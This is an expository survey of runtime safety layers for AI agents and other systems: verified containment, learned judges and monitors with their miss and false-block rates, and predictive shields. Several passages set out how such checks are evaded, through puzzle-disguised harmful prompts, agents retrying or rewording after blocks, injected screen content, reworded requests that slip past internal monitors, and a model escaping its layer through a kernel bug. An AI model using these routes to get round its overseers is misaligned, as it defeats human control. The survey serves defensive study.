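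The proof compares a simple blueprint of how the layer should behave with a detailed description of the software. Both accept the same actions and must define a response to every action in every state. When the model issues an action *a*, the blueprint moves from state *b* to state *b*′ and produces a boundary event *d*, while the software moves from state *s* to state *s*′ and produces a boundary event *e*. A refused action produces an event with no effect. The policy is a condition on each step, written Π(*b*, *a*, *d*, *b*′) for the blueprint and Φ(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) for the software.

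A relation *R* specifies which states of the two systems correspond, and a relation *Q* does the same for events. The software refines the blueprint if three conditions hold:

1. **Start.** The initial states correspond: (*b*₀, *s*₀) ∈ *R*.
2. **Step.** If (*b*, *s*) ∈ *R* and action *a* takes the software from *s* to *s*′ with event *e*, then the same action can take the blueprint from *b* to some *b*′ with some event *d*, such that (*b*′, *s*′) ∈ *R* and (*d*, *e*) ∈ *Q*.
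3. **Safety.** For every pair of steps matched in this way, Π(*b*, *a*, *d*, *b*′) ⇒ Φ(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′).

The payment cap illustrates these conditions. Suppose the blueprint stores one number, the total paid to the roofer today, while the software stores a list of payments. The states correspond if the list adds up to the number. At the start, the list is empty and the number is zero, so the first condition holds. Now suppose a bug makes the software pay the roofer £300 without adding the payment to its list. The blueprint has to match this payment, so its number rises to 300, but the list still adds up to zero. The second condition fails, and the proof checker rejects the software.

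The soundness theorem says that if the blueprint obeys Π at every step for every possible sequence of actions, and the software refines the blueprint, then

Φ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) holds for every step *i* ≥ 0,

whatever AI system chooses the actions. To prove this, take any run of the software. The start condition gives a matching initial state of the blueprint, and the step condition then gives a matching blueprint step for each software step, using the same actions. The blueprint obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, including this one. By the safety condition, the software therefore obeys its own policy at each step.

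Ray's result on gates also covers every sequence of proposals, but it describes an ideal gate. Containment verification extends the guarantee towards the program that actually runs.

### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem covers events included in the description of the software. Applying it to the outside world requires a further assumption, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, that every externally visible effect the agent can cause passes through the layer and appears in the description as an event. If the agent can also run Python without going through the layer, the theorem remains true but no longer ensures protection. A sandbox can help make the assumption true by removing such routes.

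Along with this assumption, the policy and the proof checker, the trusted base includes the relations *R* and *Q*, since a badly chosen correspondence could match a harmful event in the software with a harmless one in the blueprint. It also includes the compiler that turns verified Dafny code into Python and a small piece of code that converts the AI's output into an action. The AI, its training and its prompts are not part of the base.

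The description of the software omits timing, side channels, hardware faults and the effects of several processes running at once, so the proof does not cover most of Lampson's covert channels. Other verified layers have similar trusted bases. *Agenra* (2026) describes a verified core that checks each tool call and uses up the required approval before the tool runs. The core relies on unverified Python code to deliver the calls, on declarations of where data came from, and on the judgments of scanners and human reviewers.

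Moon and Varshney argue that their remaining assumptions concern ordinary, deterministic code, which does not become less reliable as AI improves. This is true of the proof but less clearly true of effect exclusivity, because a more capable model might find a kernel bug that a weaker one would miss and that would let it bypass the layer.

### Rules that applied to nothing

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, whose central loop passes each action from the model to the code that carries it out. The interface has four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an allowlist, and take no more than a set number of steps.

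Over four runs, language models wrote the blueprints, descriptions and proofs for two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through a workflow.

The runs compared safety rules that the language model wrote with and without an information barrier, which blocked its access to the workflow's code. The barrier is meant to prevent rules that merely describe what the code already does, since such rules would hold however unsafe the code was.

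The barrier mattered for a different reason on the document workflow, whose effects had no entry in the template. The workflow keeps a list of documents it has read and an allowlist of those it may read. The template's nearest equivalents were a list of tool calls and an allowlist of tools. With the barrier, the language model put the documents in the list of tool calls, so the rule about tools checked the documents. Without the barrier, the model distinguished documents from tool calls and left the list of tool calls empty at every step.

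The rule that every tool call must be on the allowlist therefore had no calls to apply to, and it would have held even if the workflow had read every forbidden document on the computer.

Three quality checks failed to catch this:

- The first confirmed that the specification was valid Dafny code.
- The second removed most of the proof's content and confirmed that Dafny then rejected it. A specification that needs no real proof would fail this check.
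- The third inserted a plausible mistake into the proof and again confirmed that Dafny rejected it.

The second and third checks treated the proof as a whole. Parts of it proved substantive properties, such as that the step counter and the history stayed consistent. Damaging the proof broke those parts, so Dafny rejected the damaged versions, as the checks required. The rule about tool calls was empty, so it needed no proof and did not affect the result.

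Moon and Varshney propose checking that each rule has something to apply to, and this check would catch the problem. It would require finding a sequence of actions that puts at least one entry in the list of tool calls. No such sequence exists, so the specification would fail.

Somebody would still need to interpret the results of this check. The same specification left the list of file reads empty, with a comment that the workflow had no step for reading files. If the comment is correct, that empty rule is harmless, but the check would flag it too. Another test would be to remove the document allowlist from the workflow itself and try the proof again. If Dafny still accepted the proof, it could not have depended on the allowlist.

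Four runs on a very small framework can't show how often language models write empty rules.

### Narrow actions and general commands

The proof's usefulness depends heavily on the list of actions. Suppose the payments assistant has two types of action, sending a given text to a given address and paying a given amount to a given account. The proof covers every possible account and amount, and a rule about the cap has a definite meaning for each. The assistant can't delete a file, because neither action does that.

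A third type, "run this command", would accept any text that a computer's command line accepts. A command can delete files, contact the bank or start another program. The gate could block commands that contain the bank's address, but a command can assemble the address from fragments or run a script that the assistant saved earlier. Predicting what a command will do means predicting what a program will do, so Rice's theorem applies again. The proof may still succeed, but it establishes only that the assistant ran permitted commands. Moon and Varshney write that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive".

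A layer can recover some control by checking a command's effects instead of its text, as Sistla and colleagues do with Tether. This catches, for example, a network request made inside a Python script. But a program's requests to the operating system concern files and connections, so a rule about something users care about, such as paying the roofer, has to be translated into those terms.

Limiting an agent to a few kinds of action doesn't necessarily limit what it can do. An agent that operates a computer through its screen may need little more than clicking and typing to do almost anything a person can do on that computer. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. A rule about clicks would have to take the screen into account, and interpreting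 the screen requires a model that can be wrong.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL's design to such agents. The planner has to write the whole plan before anything appears on the screen, so the plan includes branches for many situations. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, and no text on the screen could add a step to the plan. But an attacker could still manipulate how the agent carried out existing steps. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

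Narrow actions can also combine into a general command language. In one of Garby and colleagues' banking tasks, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any of the tools, so anyone who controlled the file could control the agent. With CaMeL's checks switched off, two attacks succeeded this way, although separating planning from reading should have stopped them. A check on each call still works, because an instruction in the file has no effect until it becomes a call.

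The drawback of a narrow list is that the agent can do only what its designers provided for. It is also unclear how well the proofs scale. Moon and Varshney say that wider interfaces need more proof cases, and they have not yet tried the method on frameworks with dozens of action types.

### Removing layers from a working system

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested a narrow list of actions in business software for managing clients. The language model could propose only actions for which the software had a typed contract. The contract for creating a client, for example, states which details are required, who may create clients, how to check the details and which of the application's own functions then creates the record. Sohail and Haider measured what happened when they switched parts of their code off. Unlike Moon and Varshney, they did not prove the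 code correct.

They removed three layers together. One hid actions the user had no permission to perform, another checked an action's details before it ran, and the third held sensitive actions until the user confirmed them. The application's own checks on permissions and data stayed on throughout. Many of the 25 tasks were designed to provoke mistakes.

| Result | All layers on | Three layers off |
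|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe changes that reached the database | 0 | 2 |
| Ambiguous requests referred back to the user | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Average time for a routine action | About 6.0 seconds | About 4.5 seconds |

The layers slowed each action slightly but helped the model finish more tasks. When a request to create a client lacked an email address and phone number, the check listed the missing details and the model asked the user for them. Without the check, the model received only a general error message, guessed values and succeeded on the third attempt. Multi-step tasks also failed more often without the pause for confirmation.

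The evidence on safety is weaker than the table suggests. If the layers made no difference, two unsafe changes occurring at random would both fall in the unprotected condition about a quarter of the time. Sohail and Haider ran each task only once per condition, with GPT-4o-mini, a small model far behind current ones. They removed all three layers at once, so the results can't show how much each one contributed. The permission filter's effect doesn't depend on the model, though, because the filter removes forbidden actions from the list in code.

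In both unsafe changes, the model edited the wrong client's record. The user had permission to make the change, the details were in the right format, and the change passed the application's own checks. In one case, the user had asked to update John's phone number, and there were three clients called John.

With the layers on, the software listed all three matching clients and changed nothing until the user picked one. Its rule was that exactly one client must match the request, which a machine can check. The user wants the change to go to the client they have in mind. Following the rule usually ensures this, but if the user's John is missing from the database and one other John is in it, the request passes the check despite matching the wrong client.

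## Layers that judge meaning

Code can apply a rule such as "exactly one client must match", although the rule occasionally picks the wrong client. No such rule can identify some other harms. Whether an email discloses personal data, whether advice about a medicine is dangerous and whether an account of a bill is deceptive depend on what the words mean, and often on facts about the reader. The same advice about a dose may be right for an adult and dangerous for a child. A layer that has to stop such text while letting most other text through needs a judge that can interpret it.

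### What a fixed rule can settle about text

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) compare rules about a model's output by how much a checker has to work out. A simple program can exactly enforce a rule about form, such as a list of banned phrases. A rule about truth is much harder to enforce, even for statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers, where nobody disputes what the words mean. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no machine can list exactly the true statements of this kind, so no procedure can block every false one and pass every true one.

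A rule about effects would forbid any message that leads its reader to do something harmful. Amer and colleagues prove that no procedure can apply this rule exactly if the reader perfectly carries out any program described to them, with unlimited time and memory. People are not like that, and Amer and colleagues warn that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion". With payments, a gate can avoid the problem by waiting for the forbidden action. It can't do that here, because the forbidden action is handing over the text.

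These theorems don't rule out an exact filter for real models, which stop at a maximum length, so such a filter exists in principle as an enormous list. They also don't establish how often a filter must err. For any pattern of use, there is a filter that passes the permitted texts from a large collection of likely ones and blocks everything else. It never passes a forbidden text and almost never blocks a permitted one. But building it would require knowing which of the likely texts are permitted, a judgment the layer lacks.

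### Rules learned from examples

In practice, developers train a model to make the judgment. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the judges that Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers start from a "constitution", a plain-language account of what is permitted and forbidden, and use it to generate artificial conversations. They label each one harmful or harmless, and train the judge to give the harmful ones high scores. Then they choose a threshold score for refusal. In some tests, they set it so that the judge would refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations.

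The learned score and the threshold replace a written rule. In one sense they are a complete specification, since every number in the judge is on file and they cover every possible input. But nobody can tell from those numbers what they forbid, so the only way to compare the rule with what people want is to try cases. People can read the constitution, but the judge applies what it learned from the examples, and it would still score a case unlike any of them, such as Hart's toy car, even if nobody had thought about toy cars.

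Another method gives a general-purpose model the written policy each time it has to decide. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes such a judge for the company's coding agent. Its instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, a list of exceptions, and a description of which servers and accounts the user trusts. Under them, anything the agent does on its own initiative counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Fixed lists come first, so actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, never reach the judge.

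Users can read and edit these rules, which makes it easier to check whether they are adequate, but how the model interprets a word such as "unauthorised" still depends on its training. Neither method settles what should count as harmful. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser says that "human values seem to be a moving target".

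### Filters weaker than the model

Because a judge has to read everything, developers usually make it much smaller and faster than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) studies what that gap in computing power does to a filter. The paper considers a powerful, untrusted model with two filters. A prompt filter reads each request before the model does, and an output filter reads each answer before anyone acts on it. The prompt filter's builders may train it on data and on the model's answers to test prompts. But the filter can't inspect the model's internals, has to run much faster than the model, and must let most innocent prompts through.

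The main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are sealed messages that are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to open. Using more machines at once doesn't speed this up. To anyone with less time, a suitably made puzzle looks like random noise. The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe. It shows that, if they do, a harmful request can be hidden in an innocent-looking prompt so that the model has time to find it but the filter does not.

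Let *α* be the share of innocent prompts that the filter blocks, and *β* the share of disguised harmful prompts that it misses. A filter that cannot tell the two kinds apart blocks almost exactly the same share of each, so

1 − *β* ≈ *α*.

If it blocks only 1% of innocent prompts, it misses about 99% of the disguised ones.

Two further theorems don't limit the filter's speed, but they assume that the model cooperates with the person sending the prompt. Then even a filter more powerful than the model fails, as long as it can't break standard cryptography. Another theorem extends the result to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

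For output filters, Ball and colleagues define harm by a measure that neither the model nor the filter can access, although both may have learned from examples of it. The measure represents eventual outcomes. One of their examples of harm is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a firm exclude certain kinds of client. They prove that for every model there is another, about equally fast, whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model, because in the proof, working out the harm takes even longer than running the filter.

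### Whether judgment can sit outside the model

Ball and colleagues concluded from these results that an aligned system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". The theorems support a weaker claim, that some models, but not necessarily all, defeat every efficient filter. The model in the main proof is specially designed to look for hidden puzzles and follow what it finds, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that this behaviour may be "contrived".

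*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version, replies that an outside body that can't see inside a model needs a filter that works for any model, so a single counterexample is enough to rule one out. This is right for a regulator that wants to certify one filter for all models. A developer, however, needs a filter only for its own model, much as CSER said that engineers need to judge only particular programs. Still, ordinary testing wouldn't tell the developer much about whether its model behaved like the one in the proof, because that model almost never behaves harmfully when given innocent prompts.

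The theorem also requires a wide variety of innocent prompts, since the puzzle has to be hidden among them. It doesn't apply to a system that accepts only a few fixed requests.

The paper rules out a guarantee from a filter that is much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. It does not show that judgment works any better inside the model. The abstract and conclusion of the 2026 version no longer mention intelligence and judgment. Their claim is now that filtering needs about as much computing power as the model uses, together with access to its internals. A separate judge could have both. Quanta Magazine reports that Greg Gluch, a co-author, takes the work as a resounding "no" to aligning models externally without understanding how they work inside. That is fair if aligning them means guaranteeing the result for every model.

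In 2025, Ball and colleagues raised another objection to strong judges, which they also applied to Scientist AI, a proposed system that predicts without pursuing goals. They argued that if a trustworthy filter were as capable as the untrusted model, there would be no reason to use the untrusted model. One answer is that doing a task and judging it are different jobs. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe a reviewer that OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. The main agent is trained to finish tasks, so it tends to treat requests for approval as obstacles. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead, and OpenAI can test and improve that decision separately.

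Sawaf (2026) makes a more general case for separation in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*. When a system checks its own conduct, whatever corrupts the conduct may also corrupt the check. Even a flawless internal check could not give outsiders independent proof that it had worked, just as a company's employees can't independently audit its accounts. Sawaf therefore proposes a judgment layer between the system and its users that would be accountable to someone other than the developer and keep its decisions open to inspection.

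This argument is about who should control the judge, and Sawaf does not test how well such a judge would perform. As described, the layer reads what users send and what the system produces, which is where Ball and colleagues place their filters. If it were much weaker than the model, their theorem would apply to it, however independent its owners were. The two positions still overlap, since Sawaf wants outside overseers to have deep access to the system, and Ball and colleagues say that government auditors should have access to a model's internals.

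It is unclear how much that access helps in practice. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external guards miss a rich source of evidence because they are "blind to what happens inside the model". Cunningham and colleagues found that simple detectors reading the model's internal activity picked up signals that their external judges missed, and Anthropic's system now combines the two. But *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports less success with 344 requests that a model refused when they were blunt but answered when they were reworded. Three monitors that read internal activity each missed between 259 and 270 of the reworded versions, or more than three-quarters. The monitors relied on the model's internal representation of how harmful a request was, and the rewording had changed that too.

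### Misses against false blocks

Suppose the payments assistant drafts 1,000 emails to people who are not on the approved list, and 20 of them contain personal data. A judge gives each email a score between 0 and 1. With invented but realistic numbers, the choice of threshold might look like this:

| Block if the score is at least | Forbidden emails missed | Permitted emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
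| 0.9 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 980 (0.5%) |
| 0.6 | 3 of 20 (15%) | 49 of 980 (5%) |
| 0.3 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 294 of 980 (30%) |
| 0 | 0 of 20 | 980 of 980 (100%) |

At a threshold of 0.6, the judge wrongly blocks only 5% of permitted emails. But permitted emails are so much more common than prohibited ones that they make up about three-quarters of the 66 emails it blocks.

The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If one leak does as much harm as 100 wrongly blocked emails, a threshold of 0.6 does the least harm of the four, equivalent to 349 wrongly blocked emails in total. If one leak is as bad as 1,000 wrongly blocked emails, blocking everything does the least harm. The user has to supply this ratio, which is as much a part of the specification as the wording of the rule.

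Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, to show how far better engineering can improve these numbers. Any given information and tolerated miss rate have a lowest possible false-block rate. The rule that achieves it ranks everything the judge might read by how much more common it is among forbidden emails than among permitted ones, then blocks from the top of the list until the miss rate is low enough. Any other rule blocks something lower on the list while passing something higher, so it blocks more permitted emails to catch the same number of forbidden ones. A wrapper that adds a vote, a second opinion or another round of checking therefore cannot beat this limit if it uses the same information. A second judge may still improve on the first by detecting something in the email that the first one missed, but the text of the email limits how well any of them can do.

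Giving a judge new information can shift the limit itself. Anthropic's earlier judges scored requests and answers separately, while a later one scored each answer together with its request. Cunningham and colleagues set both systems to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations and had testers try to get past them. The testers found 13 serious ways past the earlier system in 695,000 attempts and 2 past the later one in 226,000, about half as many per attempt. The comparison is uncertain because the later system's rate rests on only two cases and the systems guarded different models.

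A judge also has to be able to use the information. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and instructions that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from text returned by a tool. No judge could do better than chance without knowing the source. When given the source, a judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised action the higher score in about 97% of pairs, but one with 3 billion did so in only 56%. Extra information can also make a judge worse, as Anthropic found in tests where the judge saw the agent's own explanations and the results of its tools. Anthropic therefore removes both before the judge reads a session. Both also give the agent a chance to talk the judge into a bad decision.

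Small miss rates build up over a long task. If each action has an independent chance *q* of breaking the rule, and the judge misses a share *β* of violations, the chance that at least one gets through in *H* actions is

1 − (1 − *qβ*)^*H*.

When 1% of actions are violations and the judge misses 5% of them, this comes to about 9.5% over 200 actions.

### Calibrating 23 judges

Ray tested 23 judges on the same 132 short instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant. Given one instruction of each kind, the judges scored the attacker's higher between 66% and 86% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

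Ray then tried to guarantee each judge's miss rate by setting its threshold from its scores on known violations. With a 5% target, the resulting thresholds would have made all 23 judges block everything.

This result reflects the small number of examples more than the quality of the judges. With *n* known violations, a new one of the same kind has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of scoring below all of them, and nothing in the data can rule that out. Ray set the thresholds using half of the 35 violations at a time, either 17 or 18, so the chance was at least 1/19, or 5.3%. A guarantee of 5% needs at least 19 known violations, so even a judge that never made a mistake would have had to block everything.

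The results at looser targets are more informative about the judges. With a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from 2024, missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of permitted requests. With a target of 20%, it missed about 14%, but with so few examples the true figure could have been as high as 26%. The instructions also lacked the context that a judge would have in use. The guarantee holds only if later violations resemble the known ones, and people trying to get past a judge look for violations that don't.

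### What the agent does after a block

To see how judges perform in use, Ray had two of them guard an agent while it worked, over 949 episodes in each condition:

| | No judge | 3-billion-parameter judge | 7-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Tool calls stopped | – | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge cut successful attacks by more than 90%, largely by stopping most of what the agent tried to do. If each attack depended on one particular call, stopping 78% of calls at random would have left about ten attacks, so the judge's ability to tell harmful calls from harmless ones accounts for only part of the improvement. The larger judge interfered much less, and its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

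The judges also changed what the agent did next. When Ray compared 389 tasks with and without the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. After a refusal, an agent may reword its request, try another tool or open a file it would otherwise have left alone, and any of these can lead it into an attack it would have missed. Some of the difference may be variation between runs.

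A test on a fixed set of actions can't settle how a judge will perform, because assistants may respond differently to being blocked. Suppose two assistants both try to email a stranger about the tenant's chemotherapy. When the judge blocks the message, one gives up and the other rewrites it and tries again. They look identical in a test that scores only first attempts and in records of what they do without a judge. But if each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting past the judge, the second assistant succeeds within five attempts about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Ray proves that no method limited to static scores and unguarded runs can tell such cases apart. Retrying does not, however, help an assistant exceed the payment cap.

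A judge that uses earlier attempts can do better than one that treats each action as new. Ray calculated this exactly for a simple model of an agent that retries after a block. With the risk of an unsafe result held to 5%, the best rule that used the whole history had a penalty for blocking of 0.55, compared with 1.14 for the best fixed threshold.

Developers limit how often an agent can retry after a block. When Anthropic's judge blocks an action, it returns a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and prompts the user. Trębacz and colleagues describe a similar limit for Codex. They report that the agent finds an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases, which makes false blocks much less disruptive, but the same persistence is a risk when the block was correct.

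### Judges in everyday use

Judges that watch for a narrow subject now interrupt very few people. In 2025, Anthropic's weapons judges refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the refusal rate to 0.05% by using a first judge that needs little computing power and passes suspicious conversations to a second that needs more. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The 0.05% rate measures only how often the system flags ordinary use, not how much it misses.

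Where a miss could be catastrophic, Anthropic has chosen a threshold near the bottom of the table. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic again kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of concern about its greater hacking ability. Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than the less restricted Opus 5.

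Judges of agents' actions have a harder job, because the same command may be right for one user and wrong for another. Anthropic's judge for its coding agent works in two stages. The first is quick and errs on the side of blocking, and the second thinks more carefully about whatever the first one flags:

| | Permitted actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
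| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. The miss figures come from only 52 real actions, so the true miss rate for both stages together could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

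Rates like these depend heavily on which cases the testers choose. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account, describes a test of deliberately ambiguous cases in which the same product missed 81% of unauthorised actions. OpenAI's figures are better but come from different cases. Trębacz and colleagues report that the Codex reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox and stopped 90.3% of artificial examples in which the agent overstepped its instructions. They warn that the reviewer guarantees nothing, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

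The practical alternative to these judges is usually a person clicking "approve". *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers each completed a coding session in which one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The company ran this comparison on its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where approving a bad command had no consequences for them.

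## Layers that predict consequences

Unlike a judge, a gatekeeper predicts what an action would lead to, so it can enforce rules about results, such as "never fly into the ground". To enforce that rule, a gate must block the action before the aircraft crashes. Engineers have used predictive layers since the 1990s on machines whose physics they understand well. It is much less clear whether the approach can work for AI agents whose actions affect people, companies and living things.

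### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex design gives a machine two controllers. One is complex and performs well but is unverified. The other is simple and performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the verified controller takes over when something threatens safety.

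The switch depends on whether a state is recoverable, meaning that the simple controller could keep the machine safe from there indefinitely. Before each step, a monitor predicts where the complex controller's command could lead. If every possible result is recoverable, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. A machine that starts in a recoverable state never reaches an unsafe one, because each step either leads to another recoverable state or the simple controller takes over while recovery is still possible. The argument holds whatever the complex controller does, so that controller can be a neural network that nobody understands.

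The simple controller matters because blocking isn't always safe. Blocking a payment leaves the money where it is, but if a layer blocks a pilot's commands and does nothing else, a descending aircraft keeps descending.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes a method that gradually adjusts the complex controller's command instead of switching to a backup. According to the paper, methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers. A layer of this kind lets engineers use a new controller without waiting for those methods.

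### Pulling up before the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies this design to fighter aircraft. Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground, for instance because they lose consciousness in a sharp turn or are concentrating on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

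The system tracks the aircraft's position against a map of the terrain. According to Aerospace Testing International, it warns the pilot when a crash is imminent, takes control if the pilot doesn't respond, and hands control back once the aircraft is on a safe path. It can simulate the recovery manoeuvre, rolling upright and pulling up, and check whether the aircraft would clear the ground, so it doesn't need a stored list of recoverable states.

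Air Combat Command reports that the system pulled up automatically 1,670 times without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. If those tests resembled real emergencies, the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed about 0.2%. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and says it can prevent 98% of these fatal crashes. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 12 saves and 13 pilots. The US Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*.

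The designers could write this specification because they had one named hazard, known physics and a safe fallback. They could define hitting the ground by comparing the aircraft's height with the terrain's. A computer can predict the aircraft's path for the next few seconds, and climbing away from the ground is nearly always safe. The terrain is also fixed, so the hazard doesn't adapt to the system.

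The specification covers only that hazard. Aircraft can also hit each other, and Weber describes a separate system to prevent such collisions. Engineers then had to combine it with the first system.

### Shields for systems that learn

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, so a learning robot will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a layer, called a shield, that stops these actions. Designers supply a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements containing words such as "always" and "until". They also supply an abstraction, a simplified model of how the environment can behave. An algorithm builds the shield from the rule and the model.

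Suppose a robot must never run out of charge away from its dock, and each step uses one unit of charge. If it has *c* units left and is *d* steps from the dock, it can get back only if *c* ≥ *d*. A step away from the dock reduces the charge to *c* − 1 and increases the distance to *d* + 1, so the shield allows it only if

*c* − 1 ≥ *d* + 1.

Suppose a robot uses one unit of charge per step and is four steps from its dock with five units left. It must not be allowed to move further away, because one more step would leave it five steps from the dock with only four units. A gate that blocked only the step that used the last unit would act too late to stop the robot from running out of charge before it reached the dock.

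In the experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases learned better. The shield doesn't depend on how the robot learns, but it does depend on the abstraction. If the abstraction leaves out a door on the way back that can close, the shield will let the robot go too far. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* argues that some model of the environment is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the environment's state.

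### Safe distances between cars

Cars are an intermediate case. Their physics is simple, but their safety depends on other drivers, whose choices can't be predicted from physics. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS assumes limits on what other drivers might reasonably do and requires the car to be safe within those limits, without predicting what the drivers will do.

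One rule sets the minimum gap behind another car. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, accelerating in the meantime, and then brakes only moderately. The gap must be at least

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*₁² / 2*B*,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the car behind and *v*₁ the speed of the car in front. The other four quantities are assumptions:

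- *ρ* is the response time of the car behind.
- *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time.
- *b* is the least it will then brake.
- *B* is the most the car in front might brake.

The first two terms of the formula give the distance the rear car covers while responding, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour. With a response time of half a second, *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be about 83 metres. If *b* is 6 instead of 4, the gap can be about 42 metres. The formula comes from physics, but somebody has to choose the four assumed values, and changing just one can halve the required gap. If the values are too cautious, the car will leave gaps so long that other drivers keep moving into them. If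 they are too optimistic, the proof remains valid but doesn't apply on a wet road where the car can't brake as hard as assumed.

RSS also had to stipulate what counts as a dangerous situation, a proper response and responsibility for a crash. It guarantees only that a car following the rules won't be to blame for a crash, as RSS defines blame, so another driver could still run into the car. That guarantee may be adequate for a manufacturer worried about liability, but not for a passenger who wants to avoid any crash.

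How far ahead a layer predicts also matters. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* points out that existing safety filters for self-driving cars mainly check that the car avoids collisions, stays on the road and can perform its next manoeuvre. A car could pass all these checks while following an instruction that leaves it unable to finish its journey on its remaining budget.

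### A guarantee relative to a model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending this kind of assurance to AI systems more generally. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

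Containment verification, described earlier, proves that the effects leaving the software obey a policy. Guaranteed safe AI would also cover what those effects go on to cause. The verifier might prove that no input leads to a forbidden result, or it might prove an upper limit on the probability of harm. If *M* is the set of world models under consideration and *ε* is the greatest acceptable risk, such a limit has the form

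P*ₘ*(harm) ≤ *ε* for every model *m* in *M*.

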